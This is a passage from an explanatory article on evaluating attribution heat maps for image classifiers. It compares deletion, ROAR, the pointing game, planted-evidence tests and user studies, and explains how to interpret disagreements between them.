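The developers of one of the compared methods made the comparison, and WaFR's search relies on removal, as the deletion test does. They report that Grad-CAM, which uses the network's internal values, located tumours on the slides better and had better deletion scores. They do not treat either removal or localisation as sufficient alone.

### Do good scores mean useful maps?

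None of these tests measures whether a map helps anyone. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation scores*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) asked 320 members of the public to judge whether a ResNet-34 had labelled a picture correctly. Each participant saw the picture, the predicted label and the classifier's confidence. Some also saw a heat map, and others saw the three most similar training pictures with that label. One heat map came from an object detector that did not use the classifier, which makes it a good control.

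The table shows the average accuracy of the participants in per cent. A third of the pictures had been altered to fool the classifier.

| Additional information | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.44 | 61.71 |
| Grad-CAM | 72.58 | 60.56 |
| Extremal Perturbations | 73.85 | 56.67 |
| Object detector | 72.06 | 61.67 |
| Three similar pictures | 76.08 | 57.20 |

The two attribution methods and the object detector did not differ significantly on ImageNet. On dog breeds, people who saw maps from Extremal Perturbations did significantly worse than those who saw no map.

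Heat maps did seem to help people judge the classifier's labels on unaltered ImageNet pictures. Nguyen and colleagues weighted the pictures to reflect how often easy and hard cases occur. With this weighting, accepting or rejecting labels by the classifier's confidence alone was 80.79% accurate. People who also saw the picture reached 84.79%, and those with heat maps reached up to 88.77%. But the object detector's maps helped similarly, so part of the gain may have come from drawing attention to the object rather than from what the map showed about the classifier.

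Nguyen and colleagues also scored the maps with the pointing game and two measures of overlap with a marked box. All three correlated poorly with how accurately people judged the labels. This is good evidence against substituting localisation scores for a user study, though it covers only two attribution methods and one task. The study did not include deletion scores, so it does not show whether those would predict usefulness any better.

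A method that scores well on deletion may not produce maps that people find useful. Nguyen and colleagues dropped Integrated Gradients after a pilot study because people found its maps too noisy to use, yet it had the best deletion scores of the eleven existing methods in Zhang and McMillan's comparison. Usefulness also depends on the task. The grass map would hardly help someone identify a clearly visible cow, but it would be the most useful map for a developer about to deploy the classifier on beaches.

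### Which test for which purpose

The table compares the main tests. "Planted evidence" refers to experiments in which researchers alter the data so that a model has to use a known feature.

| Test | Question | Model tested | Annotation | Cost | Main error | Suitable control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion and insertion | Does the output depend on the top-ranked features? | The original | None | About 100 runs per picture | Distribution shift | Random pixels and random blocks |
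| Removal after training with random gaps | Does it still depend on them once the model is used to gaps? | A fine-tuned copy | Class labels | One fine-tuning, then repeated runs | The copy may use other features | A random map, and the same test on the original |
| ROAR and KAR | Do these features carry information about the class? | New networks | Class labels | 25 trainings per ranking in the original design | Class information leakage and a preference for smooth maps | Random pixels and random blocks |
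| Pointing game | Is the highest point where people marked the object? | The original | Boxes or outlines | One map per object category | The model may use something else | The centre of the picture |
| Planted evidence | Does the method find a feature the model must use? | A specially trained one | None by hand | At least one training | Success may not carry over to other features | A random map |
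| User study | Does the map help people with a task? | The original | People's answers | Dozens of participants per method | The help may have nothing to do with the model | No map, and an object detector's map |

**Debugging a model** requires testing that model. A developer with a suspicious map can remove the highlighted region, try several replacement values, and compare the fall in output with the fall from removing a block of the same size elsewhere. The developer can also examine the pictures that count as misses in the pointing game, though the score itself isn't useful here. A planted-evidence test can show beforehand whether the attribution method would reveal the kind of fault the developer fears. ROAR can't identify what the classifier uses, and in the cow example it ranks the more reassuring map higher. Once the fault is known, however, ROAR can show that the same pictures contain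 better evidence, because a network trained without backgrounds reaches 100%.

**Choosing an attribution method** should begin with tests that can rule methods out. Scrambling the weights takes little compute, and planting a feature is feasible if the developer can train a model. The developer can then run removal tests on the remaining methods, using the network and data in question and removing patches instead of single pixels, in both orders. If the network handles gaps badly, fine-tuning a copy on random gaps is worth the extra training. Duan and colleagues' results suggest that a ranking of methods made late in training will probably hold for the finished network but not for a different type of network.

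A published comparison also has to state its settings. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item reporting checklist for studies that use attributions, arguing that the results are meaningful only relative to the assumptions behind them. Test scores likewise depend on the replacement value, the patch size, the step spacing, the output recorded and how the maps are processed.

ROAR and KAR are best suited to **finding informative features in data**, because it doesn't matter which features the first network happened to use. A biologist looking for genes related to a disease would want to find them even if one particular model had relied on other genes. If there are only a few candidate features, the experimenter can remove each one and retrain without using an attribution map, which also avoids removing a differently shaped region from each picture.

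### Reading a disagreement

A map that does well on deletion but badly under ROAR may have correctly identified features that a new network does not need, as the grass map did. But its top-ranked pixels may also be scattered, which helps on deletion and hurts under ROAR, or the outline of the removed area may have revealed the class. Repeating both tests with the same patches for every map removes most of the difference in smoothness. Training a network on the masks alone, as Rong and colleagues did, shows how much the outlines could reveal. If neither scattering nor outlines explain the conflict, the pictures probably contain other evidence that the original model did not need.

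When a map scores well on ROAR but not on deletion, it may show informative features that this model does not use. It may also just be smooth. If removing a random block of the same area lowers the retrained model's accuracy as much as removing the features the map highlights, the ROAR result is no evidence for the map.

The most useful disagreement between deletion and the pointing game occurs when the highlighted area lies off the object but removing it sharply lowers the output. A shortcut could cause this, but so could damage from the unnatural-looking gap. Testing the classifier on pictures where the suspected shortcut and the object suggest different answers can show which explanation is right without removing anything. In the cow example, these are the 5% of pictures with cows on sand or camels on grass, and the classifier gets all of them wrong.

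In the reverse pattern, the map hits the object but removing the object has little effect on the output. The map may still be right if the picture contains duplicate evidence, such as a second cow. Removing all the copies together tests for that. If the output still doesn't fall, the map may have outlined the object without reflecting the model, and the next check is to scramble the model's weights to see whether the map changes.

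When deletion and insertion disagree, the cause is often speckled maps or duplicated evidence. If both tests use patches of equal size, speckle no longer explains the disagreement, and the experimenter can report one ranking for necessity and another for sufficiency. When two localisation scores disagree, as they did for RISE, it is worth checking how each score treats small positive values before drawing conclusions about the method.

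Tests can agree in favour of a map that has no connection to the model. If a picture shows one large object in the middle, a map that always highlights the centre can pass the pointing game, insertion and ROAR. With the VGG16 in Danese and colleagues' study, a blob in the centre scored 0.507 on insertion, against 0.239 for a random map. Agreement between tests is good evidence for a map only if maps that ignore the model fail the same tests on the same pictures.
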